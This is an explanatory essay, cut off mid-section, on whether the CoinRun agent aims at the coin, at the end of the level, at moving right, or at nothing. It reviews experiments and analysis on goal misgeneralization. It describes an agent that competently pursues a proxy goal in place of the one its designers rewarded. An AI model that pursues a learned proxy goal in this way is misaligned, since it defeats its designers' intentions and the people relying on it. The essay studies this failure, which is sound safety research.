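# What the CoinRun agent intends: the coin, the end of the level, or neither

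## The game, the agent and the question

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers at OpenAI built it in 2018 as a test for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent gets a reward only for touching the coin, which in training always lies at the right-hand end of the level. If the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually runs past it to the end. This behavior has become a standard example of an agent learning the wrong goal. That description may be right, but it assumes that the agent has a goal and that an observer can tell what it is, and neither is obvious.

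### The rules

The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom, all of which kill the character on contact. There are also harmless crates that the character can jump onto. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game. In this original version, the only reward is a fixed one for touching the coin, with nothing for distance, speed, staying alive or reaching the end of the level. A level stops when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

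A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and there are about four billion seeds. The program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and the density of obstacles.

The variety was meant to stop agents from memorising levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, it solved 99 percent of those levels and about 67 percent of new ones. An agent trained on a new level every time solved 98 percent of levels it had never seen. So an agent trained on enough levels learns to play CoinRun in general, including how to handle its hazards. But while the layout and obstacles vary, the coin is always at the end of the level.

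Studies of CoinRun have used two versions of the game. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a revised version in Procgen Benchmark, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games. The original paints two small squares in the corner of the picture, whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The Procgen version leaves them out, which makes the game much harder. The experiments in which researchers moved the coin used the Procgen version, but much of what we know about the inside of a CoinRun network comes from an agent trained on the original, so findings from one may not apply to the other.

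The coin in the Procgen version is worth 10, so an average score of 10 means that the agent collects it every time. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with the picture blanked out to measure how well an agent can score without seeing the coin or anything else in the level. It still averaged about 5, so it got the coin in roughly half of the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right regardless of what was there.

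### How the agent learns

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the main moved-coin experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent is a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. They trained it on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

At each step the network receives only one 64×64-pixel image. It has no memory, so it keeps no information about a coin that has scrolled off the screen or about the agent's last move. A single image also doesn't directly show the character's speed, which an agent needs to know to play perfectly. In practice this seems to matter little, since Cobbe and colleagues found that giving agents several recent frames at once made only a minimal difference on the Procgen games.

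The network computes two outputs from the picture. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each available action: run left, run right, jump, drop down, some combination of these, or do nothing. The agent picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. The value function, or critic, gives a single number, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 if it is 50 steps away and about 6.1 if 500 steps away.

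The critic guides training but does not pick actions, so deleting its output from a finished agent would not change how the agent plays. The training method is called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between two phases. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and then the training program adjusts the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and actions that turned out worse less probable.

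"Better than expected" is where the critic comes in. The basic measure of how well a single step turned out is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1})$ are the critic's estimates before and after it, and $\gamma$ is the 0.999 from above. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6 before a jump and 6.5 after it. There was no reward, but $\delta_t$ comes out at about 0.49, and that counts in favour of jumping in pictures like that one. If the jump ends in the lava, there is nothing left to come, $\delta_t$ is minus 6, and jumping there becomes less likely. PPO adds up these quantities over the steps that follow, with later ones counting for less, to get an estimate $\hat{A}_t$ of the action's advantage.

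The program then changes the network so as to increase

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action, divided by the probability that the old policy gave it, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the recorded steps. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, as in these experiments, the objective gives no further reward for raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value in one round, or for lowering a bad action's probability below 0.8 times its old value. This limit, called "clipping", is the distinctive part of PPO. Without a limit like this, repeated updates on the same batch of play often change the policy so much that they ruin it.

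Two details matter for what the agent might be aiming at. First, CoinRun gives a reward only at the step where the agent touches the coin, so at nearly every step the training signal consists entirely of changes in the critic's estimate. The actor therefore learns from the coin mostly through the critic. Second, in the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, the actor and the critic are two small networks on top of the same image-processing layers. Training the critic therefore changes the actor's input, and a pattern detector in the shared layers may be there because it helps the actor or because it helps the critic.

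### Moving the coin

A default agent is one trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It plays those levels very well. Langosco and colleagues then tested it on moved-coin levels, where the coin is in a random place the character can reach.

Distribution shift is a change in the situations a system meets, so that they no longer resemble the ones it trained on. It causes trouble because two networks can behave alike on every training example and still behave differently on new ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that which of the two training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the network's random starting weights.

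The default agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and getting over obstacles. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same. The agent sometimes hits the coin on its way, so its score is well above zero. Reaching the end earns nothing and doesn't stop the game, which ends only when the agent dies, touches the coin or runs out of time. The agent can therefore reach the end with the game still running. This never happened in training, where the coin sat against the end wall and touching it ended the game. An agent trained on levels where some or all of the coins lie elsewhere, a varied-coin agent, goes for the coin much more often.

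Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. The system stays competent in the new situation but appears to pursue something other than what earned the reward. They contrast it with capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or flails. The distinction matters for safety because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working. By 2025 the CoinRun result had become a standard example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to show that a perfectly specified reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, since the agent gets the reward if and only if it collects the coin, yet it learns the goal "go to the end of the level".

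### Goals, intentions and side effects

The people who trained the agent wanted it to collect the coin, and nobody disputes this. Langosco and colleagues call this designers' goal the "intended objective", which can mislead because the intention belongs to the designers. They contrast it with the "behavioral objective", the reward that the agent appears to be optimising when one watches it play.

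Saying that an agent has a behavioural objective claims fairly little about it. In a closely related account, Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and they say explicitly that this requires no inner representation of the goal and no desire for it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. On the ordinary training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the default agent's behaviour perfectly.

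An intended outcome is one that the agent itself acts to bring about, if there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with three uses of the word "intention": intending to do something in the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The CoinRun question is about the third use, since it concerns what the agent runs to the right for, if anything. It doesn't assume that the agent makes plans for the future.

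People intend, in this sense, only some of what they knowingly bring about. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, though Alice may reasonably blame him for destroying it.

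The difference shows up in how Bob would behave if things were slightly different. In *Contrastive Intentions*, Peet lists some marks of intention that go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman and fit this case well. Bob has to work out how to make sure that the insurer pays, but not how to make sure that the car burns. He'll avoid doing anything that would lose him the payout. If Alice drives off before he lights the match, he has no reason to change his plan. Ward and colleagues formalize this kind of reasoning in a definition based on what an agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

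Some legal uses of the word are looser. "Indirect intent" also covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends, so in that sense Bob did intend to destroy the car. This usage would make the question about CoinRun much less interesting, because the default agent reaches the coin and the end together on every level it completes in training, and only the narrower sense can separate them.

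Even in the narrower sense, an agent intends its means as well as its goal. Bob intends the fire because it is how he gets the money, even though he doesn't want the fire for itself. So an agent that went to the end of the level *in order to* get the coin would intend both, with reaching the end as the means and getting the coin as the goal. An agent whose goal was to reach the end of the level, and that happened to touch a coin there, would intend only to reach the end, and touching the coin would be a side effect.

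Telling an intended effect from a merely foreseen one can be hard even with people, who can answer questions. Ethics uses this distinction in the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a long-standing "problem of closeness" with that principle: some effects are so closely tied to what a person does that it is unclear whether they are part of the means or merely foreseen. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end are about as close as two outcomes can be. The moved-coin levels separate them, but only after training and in a setting unfamiliar to the agent.

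The question, then, is what the default agent's intended outcome is. There are four candidate answers:

1. The agent aims at the end of the level, or at the wall that marks it, and touching the coin was a side effect of getting there.
2. The agent aims only to keep moving right, and it finishes up at the end because that is where moving right leads.
3. The agent aims at the coin, and it goes to the end because in training that was the way to get it.
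4. The agent has no intentions at all, and only turns pictures into probabilities of actions.

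## The view that the agent aims at the end of the level

The CoinRun result is usually read as showing that the agent aims at the end of the level. Jacob Hilton, one of the researchers behind the Procgen version of the game, wrote that the default agent was without doubt best described as "trying to get to the end of the level, not the coin". He was commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr (a username) and Langosco (2021), a forum post about the moved-coin experiments from the team that ran them.

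The evidence for this view is entirely behavioural. If the agent aims at the end of the level, then on levels where the coin has been moved, it should still reach the end competently and collect the coin only when the coin is in its way. The second prediction is hard to check because the agent collects many coins.

### Lost skill or a different goal

An agent that misses a moved coin might have a different goal, or it might be bad at an unfamiliar kind of level. To separate these explanations, Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. A failure of skill meant that the agent died or got stuck before reaching the coin or the end, on the kind of level it had trained on. A failure of goal meant that the agent missed the coin and went on to the end, on a level where the coin had been moved. An agent that runs past the moved coin and falls into the lava therefore doesn't count as having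 the wrong goal.

They ran this test on a series of agents that differed in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. The default agent had no such levels. In the conference version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues report that its habit of running past the coin was consistent across ten training runs, each with a different random seed.

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this result with a real failure of skill in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image. Moving the coin doesn't cause that kind of failure.

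One weakness is that they measured skill on levels where the coin was in its usual place. Levels with a moved coin have the same kinds of obstacles, so the skill probably carries over. But collecting a moved coin can require something the agent never had to do in training, such as turning back for a coin it has already passed. Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the agent to be capable of achieving the designer's goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if it could learn to do this with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch.

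The result also holds for a CoinRun agent that OpenAI researchers had trained and published. When jbkjr and Langosco ran it on moved-coin levels, it too ran past the coin to the end, unless it hit the coin by accident. Hilton pointed out that this agent had learned on the original version of the game, with the speed squares in the corner of the picture, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version without them. The test therefore changed the game version as well as the coin's position. The agent still got to the end, which suggests that the change of version did little harm.

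### Making the coin invisible

Any agent that runs through CoinRun levels will bump into some coins by chance. A default agent's score on moved-coin levels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same agent would get the coin if it ignored it.

The cleanest way to test whether the agent responds to the sight of the coin is to leave the coin in the level but stop drawing it. Touching it still gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, but the agent can't see it. The agent is just as good at dodging and jumping, and only a few pixels differ. If it scores higher when the coin is visible, the sight of the coin must affect its behavior. If the scores match, the agent is getting its coins by accident.

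Shah and colleagues ran this control in their replication. They put the coin at a random horizontal position, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and let it drop until it landed on something solid. They trained agents with ten random seeds, kept the best-performing version from each run and tested it on 1,000 episodes. The default agent's average reward was nearly the same whether or not it could see the coin. They concluded that it hits coins by chance on its way to the end.

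Their agent also differed from the original in two ways that make the result more convincing. They trained it with V-MPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the behaviour isn't a quirk of PPO. They also gave it a memory. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had none, so its failure to go back for a coin that was off the screen proves nothing. The network in the replication contained an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, so the agent could in principle have kept track of a coin it had passed, although nothing in training gave it a reason to learn to do this.

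The control compares averages, so it can't rule out small effects in opposite directions. Seeing a coin might draw the agent toward it when the coin lies straight ahead and make the agent jump too early when the coin lies on a ledge. These two effects could partly cancel, though it would be a coincidence if they cancelled completely.

### A policy that only moves right

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent to compare with ACE, their method, which is meant to fix the problem. They followed the original training procedure, with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, and then tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

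An agent can get the coin in most levels without aiming for it. Armstrong and colleagues tested a policy that never looks at the screen and picks at random between running right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained standard agent got it in 59.13 percent, only 3.63 percentage points more.

With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on a figure like this is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of levels doesn't explain the gap. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. This is reasonable, but the two percentages can't show it. The chance of getting the coin is roughly

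$$P(\text{coin}) = P(\text{gets as far as the coin}) \times P(\text{touches it} \mid \text{gets that far})$$

and the trained agent may differ from the rightward policy in both factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rightward policy gets as far as the coin in 70 percent of levels and the trained agent in 95 percent. Then the rightward policy touches about 79 percent of the coins it comes to, and the trained agent only about 62 percent. On those numbers the trained agent is *worse* at touching coins within its reach, even though its total is higher. With other numbers it would come out better. The invisible-coin control avoids this problem, because it compares the agent with itself.

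Armstrong and colleagues therefore also watched what the agent did. In one level it jumps over the coin, reaches the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, with the coin behind it. This is probably the most telling episode in the literature. The coin is still in the current picture, so the agent needs no memory to know about it. The coin is also reachable, since the ACE agent goes back and takes it in the same level. And the agent has already reached the end, so it would lose nothing by going back. An agent that aimed mainly at the end but also cared a little about the coin would turn round.

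This episode is limited evidence. It is one level, which Armstrong and colleagues chose because it shows the contrast well. The agent had also never before been at the end of a level with the game still running, so its jumping may just be what the network happens to output in a situation it never trained on.

Armstrong and colleagues describe another level in which the coin sits on an edge with monsters nearby. The standard agent stays on the left and never takes the coin. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent aiming for it could grab it before the monsters got close. They think the agent hesitates because it is looking for a way around the monsters to continue right. That may be so, but this agent doesn't reach the end either, and its behavior would count as a failure of skill under the definitions Langosco and colleagues used.

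### Does the coin have any pull at all?

The three studies agree on what the agent mostly does, but not on whether the coin makes any difference.

| Study | Default agent | Compared with | Result on moved-coin levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | PPO, no memory | a policy that treats the coin as invisible | goal failures somewhat less frequent than the baseline |
| Shah and colleagues | V-MPO, with memory | the same agent with the coin invisible | nearly identical reward |
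| Armstrong and colleagues | trained on the recipe of Langosco and colleagues | random rightward moves | coin in 59.13% of levels against 55.50% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the replication. If the default agent misses the coin less often than a policy that can't see it, then seeing the coin seems to help, but the replication didn't find that it does.

The gap might come from how Langosco and colleagues counted failures. They counted a failure of goal for the trained agent only when it missed the coin *and* reached the end. They describe the baseline as the rate at which an agent that ignores the coin would capture an invisible one. If they counted a miss for the baseline whenever that agent didn't capture the coin, even when it died on the way, then the trained agent's failure rate will be lower than the baseline even if it collects no more coins than an agent that ignores them.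 Their description is too short to tell whether they did this.

The figures are also hard to compare across papers. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that their score was quite different from the one in the original paper. They report that one of its authors confirmed that the baselines were different and thought their scoring method reasonable. The rate of accidental hits also varies with coin placement, because a coin that has dropped onto solid ground is easier to run into than one in an arbitrary reachable spot.

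A third possibility is that the agents differ. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that retraining an agent with a different random seed can change which goal it appears to pursue in new situations, even when its performance on familiar tests stays the same. This is a bigger concern for the work of Armstrong and colleagues, who describe a single standard agent, than for the other two studies, which each used ten seeds.

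The invisible-coin test on a single agent is the best controlled of the three, so it should carry the most weight. It indicates that the coin has little or no influence on the agent.

Even if the coin does exert a small pull on the agent, it doesn't follow that the agent wants the coin. In training, a coin was on screen whenever the agent was about to finish a level, so seeing a coin coincided with the movements the agent makes in its last few steps. A coin in the middle of a level might make those movements slightly more likely, and the agent would then touch a few more coins without aiming to touch them.

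Placing the coin where the agent must make a detour to reach it would distinguish such a habit from a weak preference. An agent with some preference for coins should sometimes go out of its way for one, by dropping to a lower platform or turning back. A habit would show up only when the coin is close to the route the agent was already taking. The agent's behavior at the wall fits a habit better, since it didn't make even an easy detour there. If the agent does have a weak preference for coins, that preference would be minor compared with whatever takes it to the end in level after level. The agent would then not be ignoring the coin completely, but its main aim would still be the end of the level.

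### What the dodging adds

Describing the agent as having a goal is attractive because its movements vary with the obstacles while its destination stays the same. It waits for one enemy, jumps over another, climbs the crates in one level and crosses a chasm in the next, and it finishes at the right-hand wall each time. If it had run into the first saw whenever the coin was out of place, nobody would have said that it had a goal of its own. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to get to the end can predict where it will be a few hundred steps later in a level that neither of them has seen.

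Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent saw and did. Work out how probable it is if it came from something pursuing a reward function $R$, averaging over many possible reward functions. Then work out how probable it is if it came from a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for turning observations into actions, averaging over many possible rules:

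$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{rule}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

The weights $w$ measure how plausible each reward function or rule was before anyone saw the trajectory. On this definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting and $P_{\text{goal}}$ is on average larger than $P_{\text{rule}}$, meaning that some goal explains the agent's behavior better than a rule does.

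They tested the definition on artificial trajectories in a small grid world. For trajectories that went straight to the goal's former location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from a goal-directed agent. For trajectories that wandered at random unless they crossed a familiar path, the probability was about 0.07. The definition can therefore separate the two kinds of failure, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the argument about CoinRun remains informal.

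The agent's dodging shows that it kept its skills when the coin was moved, so it is fair to describe its behaviour as aimed at some goal. But the dodging can't show *which* goal, because staying alive helps the agent reach the coin, reach the end of the level or simply get as far right as possible.

### Later work

These experiments used small networks and date from 2021 to 2023, but later work has confirmed the behaviour. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a new default agent with PPO and ran it on moved-coin levels with 1,000 seeds. This agent also jumped over coins in the middle of the level and kept heading right.

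They mainly wanted to know whether an agent could notice that something was wrong and ask for help. In one set of tests, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities were unusually uncertain, for example when the probability of its most likely action was unusually low compared with ordinary levels. A second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved, then chose the next action. The default agent rarely asked for help when it reached the misplaced coin. It asked most often at the far right wall.

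Trinh and colleagues suggest that at the wall the agent may realise that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. But they also conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, in which case it could hardly notice that the coin is missing. A more mundane explanation is that the game always stopped at that point in training, so the network never learned what to do next. Either way, the agent's calm at the coin and uncertainty at the wall are what we would expect if its behaviour is organised around getting to the end of the level.

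*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a stricter method to other games. It checks that the agent still performs well on levels where the right and wrong goals coincide, and separately that it scores well on the wrong goal where the two differ. The second check addresses the weakness in the original CoinRun design, which tested skill only on familiar kinds of levels.

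Maze experiments suggest that CoinRun isn't an isolated case. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), agents trained with the goal in or near one corner always learned a location rather than the goal's appearance, with every training method tested. The paper offers several possible reasons, including that a location may be simpler to learn and that the goal object may not stand out enough.

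The largest recent study of this kind, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), bears on whether such agents have anything as orderly as a goal. Brown and Young trained 108 small agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then recorded which object each agent went to when a maze contained two, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had not rewarded consistency in these choices. Yet when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Small networks can evidently behave in unfamiliar situations as though they had stable preferences, which makes it more plausible to say the same of the default agent.

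None of this work gives a reason to doubt the basic observation, but how to describe it remains open. The invisible-coin control shows that the sight of the coin makes little or no difference, but not why. The agent may register the coin and be indifferent to it, or it may fail to recognise a coin that isn't next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues mention the second possibility in their introduction, and in that case the agent might still be trying to get the coin.

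A more basic problem is that the end of every level is on the right, so an agent that wants to reach the end and an agent that only ever moves right will do the same thing on all of these tests, including jumping at the wall. Langosco and colleagues switch between the two descriptions, sometimes within a single paragraph. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, they had to change the wall so that the agent could pass through it.

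## The view that the agent aims only to keep moving right

From that experiment, Langosco and colleagues concluded that their default agent's goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall". If that is correct, the agent isn't aiming at the end of the level, and it finishes there because the level stops.

There were reasons to expect the agent to aim only to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues predict that agents will tend to learn substitutes for the rewarded goal that depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. The agent gets the coin's reward only once per level, but it can make progress to the right at almost every step. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about which goals agents learn by default, argues that training is more likely to find a simple policy because such a policy fixes fewer of the network's weights, so more settings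 of the weights produce it. The post offers this as an intuition and suggests experiments that might test it. It uses the argument to compare "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", but the argument seems to favour plain rightward movement even more, because the agent then doesn't have to recognise the end.

The saving may be small, though, because an agent has to recognise walls anyway to get over the low ones. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied an agent trained on the original version of the game, found one feature for short left-facing walls and another for long ones.

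### A place, a direction or a rule

"Moving right" can describe something the agent is trying to achieve or merely how it acts. Together with the end of the level, that gives three descriptions to compare:

- Place: the agent aims to reach the end, or the tall wall there.
- Direction: the agent aims to get as far right as possible.
- Rule: the agent presses the right key unless something is in the way, and then it jumps or waits.

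The place and direction descriptions each specify an outcome that the agent might or might not bring about, while the rule specifies only a way of acting. A character that pushes against a wall follows the rule perfectly even though it doesn't move.

Calling something the agent's behavioural objective doesn't settle which kind of thing it is. Langosco and colleagues define a reward as a function of the current state, the action and the next state, so a reward can depend on the action alone. If $x_t$ is the character's horizontal position at step $t$ and $a_t$ is its action, all three descriptions can take the form of rewards:

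$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{place}} &= 1 \text{ on first touching the end wall, otherwise } 0\\
R_{\text{direction}} &= x_{t+1} - x_t\\
R_{\text{rule}} &= 1 \text{ if } a_t \text{ includes "right", otherwise } 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Without discounting, the direction rewards for an episode add up to $x_T - x_0$, the net distance the agent moves right. An agent that maximised this sum would step back three paces if that let it go forward ten, but an agent that followed the rule would not, because it doesn't keep track of net distance.

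"Keep moving right" might be an aim like that of a person who walks for the sake of walking. But someone who wants to walk and meets a locked gate looks for another path instead of standing there moving their legs. So even this aim is about what happens in the world, and it would show in what the agent does when pressing right no longer moves it.

The rule "keep moving right" is too simple, because the agent does more than press right. *Understanding RL Vision* reports that its agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. In another, it drifted too far right in mid-air because an enemy was briefly hiding a saw, which suggests that it would have held back if the saw had been visible. Any workable rule therefore needs many exceptions for hazards. These exceptions don't make the rule a goal, because they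 could be further habits that training added to the habit of moving right.

### The passable wall

Langosco and colleagues put the trained agent into levels with an end wall it could pass through, and recorded its path and the critic's estimates along the way. If the agent was heading for the wall, it should stay there or come back after passing through.

The agent reached the wall 114 times. Each time it went through and kept moving right, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3 percent.

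The critic's estimate followed a different pattern. In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, which lasts about 120 steps, the estimate is highest at around step 35, when the character is just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. The character continues through the wall anyway.

They concluded that the two parts of the network had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic had learned a location, "move to the wall", since its estimates were high near the end whether or not a coin was there. The actor had learned a direction, "move right". They call the actor's substitute a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the wall is an unreliable substitute for the coin and the direction is an unreliable substitute for the wall. They attribute the difference to the actor and critic having different inductive biases, or built-in leanings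 towards some solutions over others. They also warn that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even when its critic has learned to value the right one.

### How the actor and the critic can disagree

The actor and the critic can disagree because each has learned something that works on every training level. On those levels, the critic's estimates are highest near the wall at the end, and much higher there than at the start, because the reward comes just after the character gets there. A step to the right therefore tends to look better than standing still or going back, so the actor learns roughly the same thing all along the level, which is to go right when it's safe. It learns nothing about what to do beyond the wall, because touching the coin ends the game.

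When the agent is tested, the critic has no say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate is 9 at the wall and 8 one step beyond it. There is no reward for that step, so

$$\delta_t = 0 + 0.999 \times 8 - 9 \approx -1.01$$

If training had continued in these levels, that step would have made the agent less likely to walk on, and it might eventually have learned to stay at the wall. But the network was no longer learning, so the drop in the estimate did not change the agent's policy.

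It is also a stretch to say that the critic has an objective, since a high forecast at the wall means only that reward usually followed there in training. The experiment does show that the actor isn't steering towards the states with the highest forecasts. So the fact that the network gives the wall a high value doesn't show that the agent wants to get there.

### What going through the wall rules out

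The result is strong evidence against the version of the place description on which the agent wants to be at the wall and would stay there if it could. Other versions are consistent with it. Armstrong and colleagues write the default agent's apparent goal as a reward of 1 for *first* getting to the right of the level. An agent with that goal has everything it wants once it arrives, so it has no reason either to stay or to leave. Training would never have distinguished this goal from wanting to stay at the wall.

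"The end of the level" is also ambiguous. If it means the wall, the agent went past the end. If it means the furthest point the character can reach, then making the wall passable moved the end further away, and an agent aiming for the end should go through the wall.

A wall the agent can walk through may also be so unlike anything in training that we can learn little from the agent's response about its behavior in ordinary levels. I think this objection applies to only part of the experiment.

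When the agent reaches the passable wall, it faces a wall with no coin beside it, as on any moved-coin level. It keeps pressing right, much as it does when it jumps against a solid wall, but this time the wall doesn't stop the character. The first step into the wall is therefore fair evidence about ordinary levels, but it adds little to what the jumping already showed.

The objection is stronger once the agent has passed the wall. The agent has no memory, so it can't record that it reached the end. The wall should stay in view for a few steps, but it is now behind the character and shows its other side, and nothing in training gave the agent a reason to go back to a wall like that. If the view ahead is open ground, it may even look like the start of a new level, where running right is correct. An agent that aimed for the end of every level could then keep running right too.

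Some evidence also suggests that the wall affects the actor. Trinh and colleagues' default agent was unusually uncertain about its next action at the far right wall, which would be unexpected if it always pressed right. Still, the test with a passable wall favours "move right" over "get to the wall and stay there". It can't distinguish an aim of moving right from a rule of always pressing right, since either would take the agent through the wall.

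### Tests that would separate the three

Psychologists faced a similar problem with rats. In the 1940s Edward Tolman's laboratory used a cross-shaped maze to study whether rats learn where food is or which way to turn, as the review *Place vs. Response Learning* describes. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol*, a guide to maze experiments with mice, explains a later form of the test, in which the experimenter always releases the animal from the same arm and puts the food in, say, the arm to its right. Then the experimenter releases it from the opposite arm. An animal that has learned where the food is now turns left, while one that has learned to turn right does so again.

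CoinRun allows comparable tests. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* points out that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end" could lead to different behavior if the agent didn't start at the left or the level didn't end at the right. Only the passable wall appears to have been tried on a default agent.

| Test | Place | Direction | Rule | Run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End wall that the character can pass through | stops or comes back, if it wants to stay at the wall | goes through | goes through | Yes: went through 114 times out of 114 |
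| Mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left | runs left | stays near the start | pushes or jumps against the wall by the start | No |
| Ordinary level, starting at the right-hand end | stays there | stays there | pushes or jumps against the end wall | No |
| Short detour to the left needed to get further right | takes the detour | takes the detour | gets stuck | No |

The mirrored level is a natural test, but the agent could easily fail it for reasons unrelated to its aim. When Shah and colleagues flipped a different agent's view upside down in a 3D game about visiting coloured spheres, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that has only approached left-facing walls may not recognise a right-facing one. If it ran left to the end anyway, that would be strong evidence for the place description, but if it didn't,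 it might only have lost its skill.

Starting an agent without memory at the right-hand end of the level would add little, because it can't tell whether it walked to the wall or began there. Armstrong and colleagues have more or less run this test already, since their agent jumped against the wall with the coin behind it. The jumping fits the aim of moving right most easily, although an agent that aimed to reach the end of the level would never have learned to stand still there either.

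The detour is the most useful of the untried tests, because it would distinguish an agent that aims to get further right from one that only follows a rule of moving right. The detour would have to fit in one picture, because the agent has no memory and would fail a longer one whatever its aim. There is some reason to think a network of this kind could pass. In the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained by the same method found their way to the top right corner of new mazes, where the path often leads away from the corner at first. But those agents had practised such detours in training, while CoinRun levels run from left to right and give little practice in going back.

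A default agent that stepped left to get further right would be hard to describe as merely following a rule to press the right key. If it got stuck instead, the question would be more open, unless a little extra training on other detours failed to help. If the rule were the best description, "the agent aims to move right" would no longer name an intended outcome.

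## The view that the agent aims at the coin

The default agent may run to the end of the level to get the coin, because that is where coins have always been. If so, it makes a mistake when it runs past a coin in the middle of a level. Someone who walks to their usual bakery and doesn't notice a new one on the way still wants bread. Similarly, the agent might aim at coins but fail to recognise one in an unusual place.

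No researcher seems to have defended this view outright, so the case for it is a reconstruction. Even Jacob Hilton, who led the study that supplies its best evidence, thinks the agent is trying to get to the end of the level. The view has some initial appeal because the agent was only ever rewarded for coins, but its main support comes from inside a trained network. That study, *Understanding RL Vision*, found that the network detects coins and that its estimate of success tends to rise when one comes into view. Removing other detectors from the same layer also changed how the agent plays.

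Their agent is suitable to examine because it too ignores moved coins, as jbkjr and Langosco found. It trained for about 2 billion time steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues' agent.

### How the researchers found a coin detector

The researchers simplified the network to make it easier to study. It has five convolutional layers rather than twelve, and no connections that let information skip a layer. A single final layer produces the critic's estimate and a score for each of nine actions, so the actor and the critic share everything except the last set of weights. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's estimate amounts to the probability of finishing the level, discounted for delay.

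The researchers concentrated on the third convolutional layer, where they could most easily recognise what the network was detecting. This layer has 32 channels. Each channel is a pattern detector that the network applies all over the picture, producing one number at each position.

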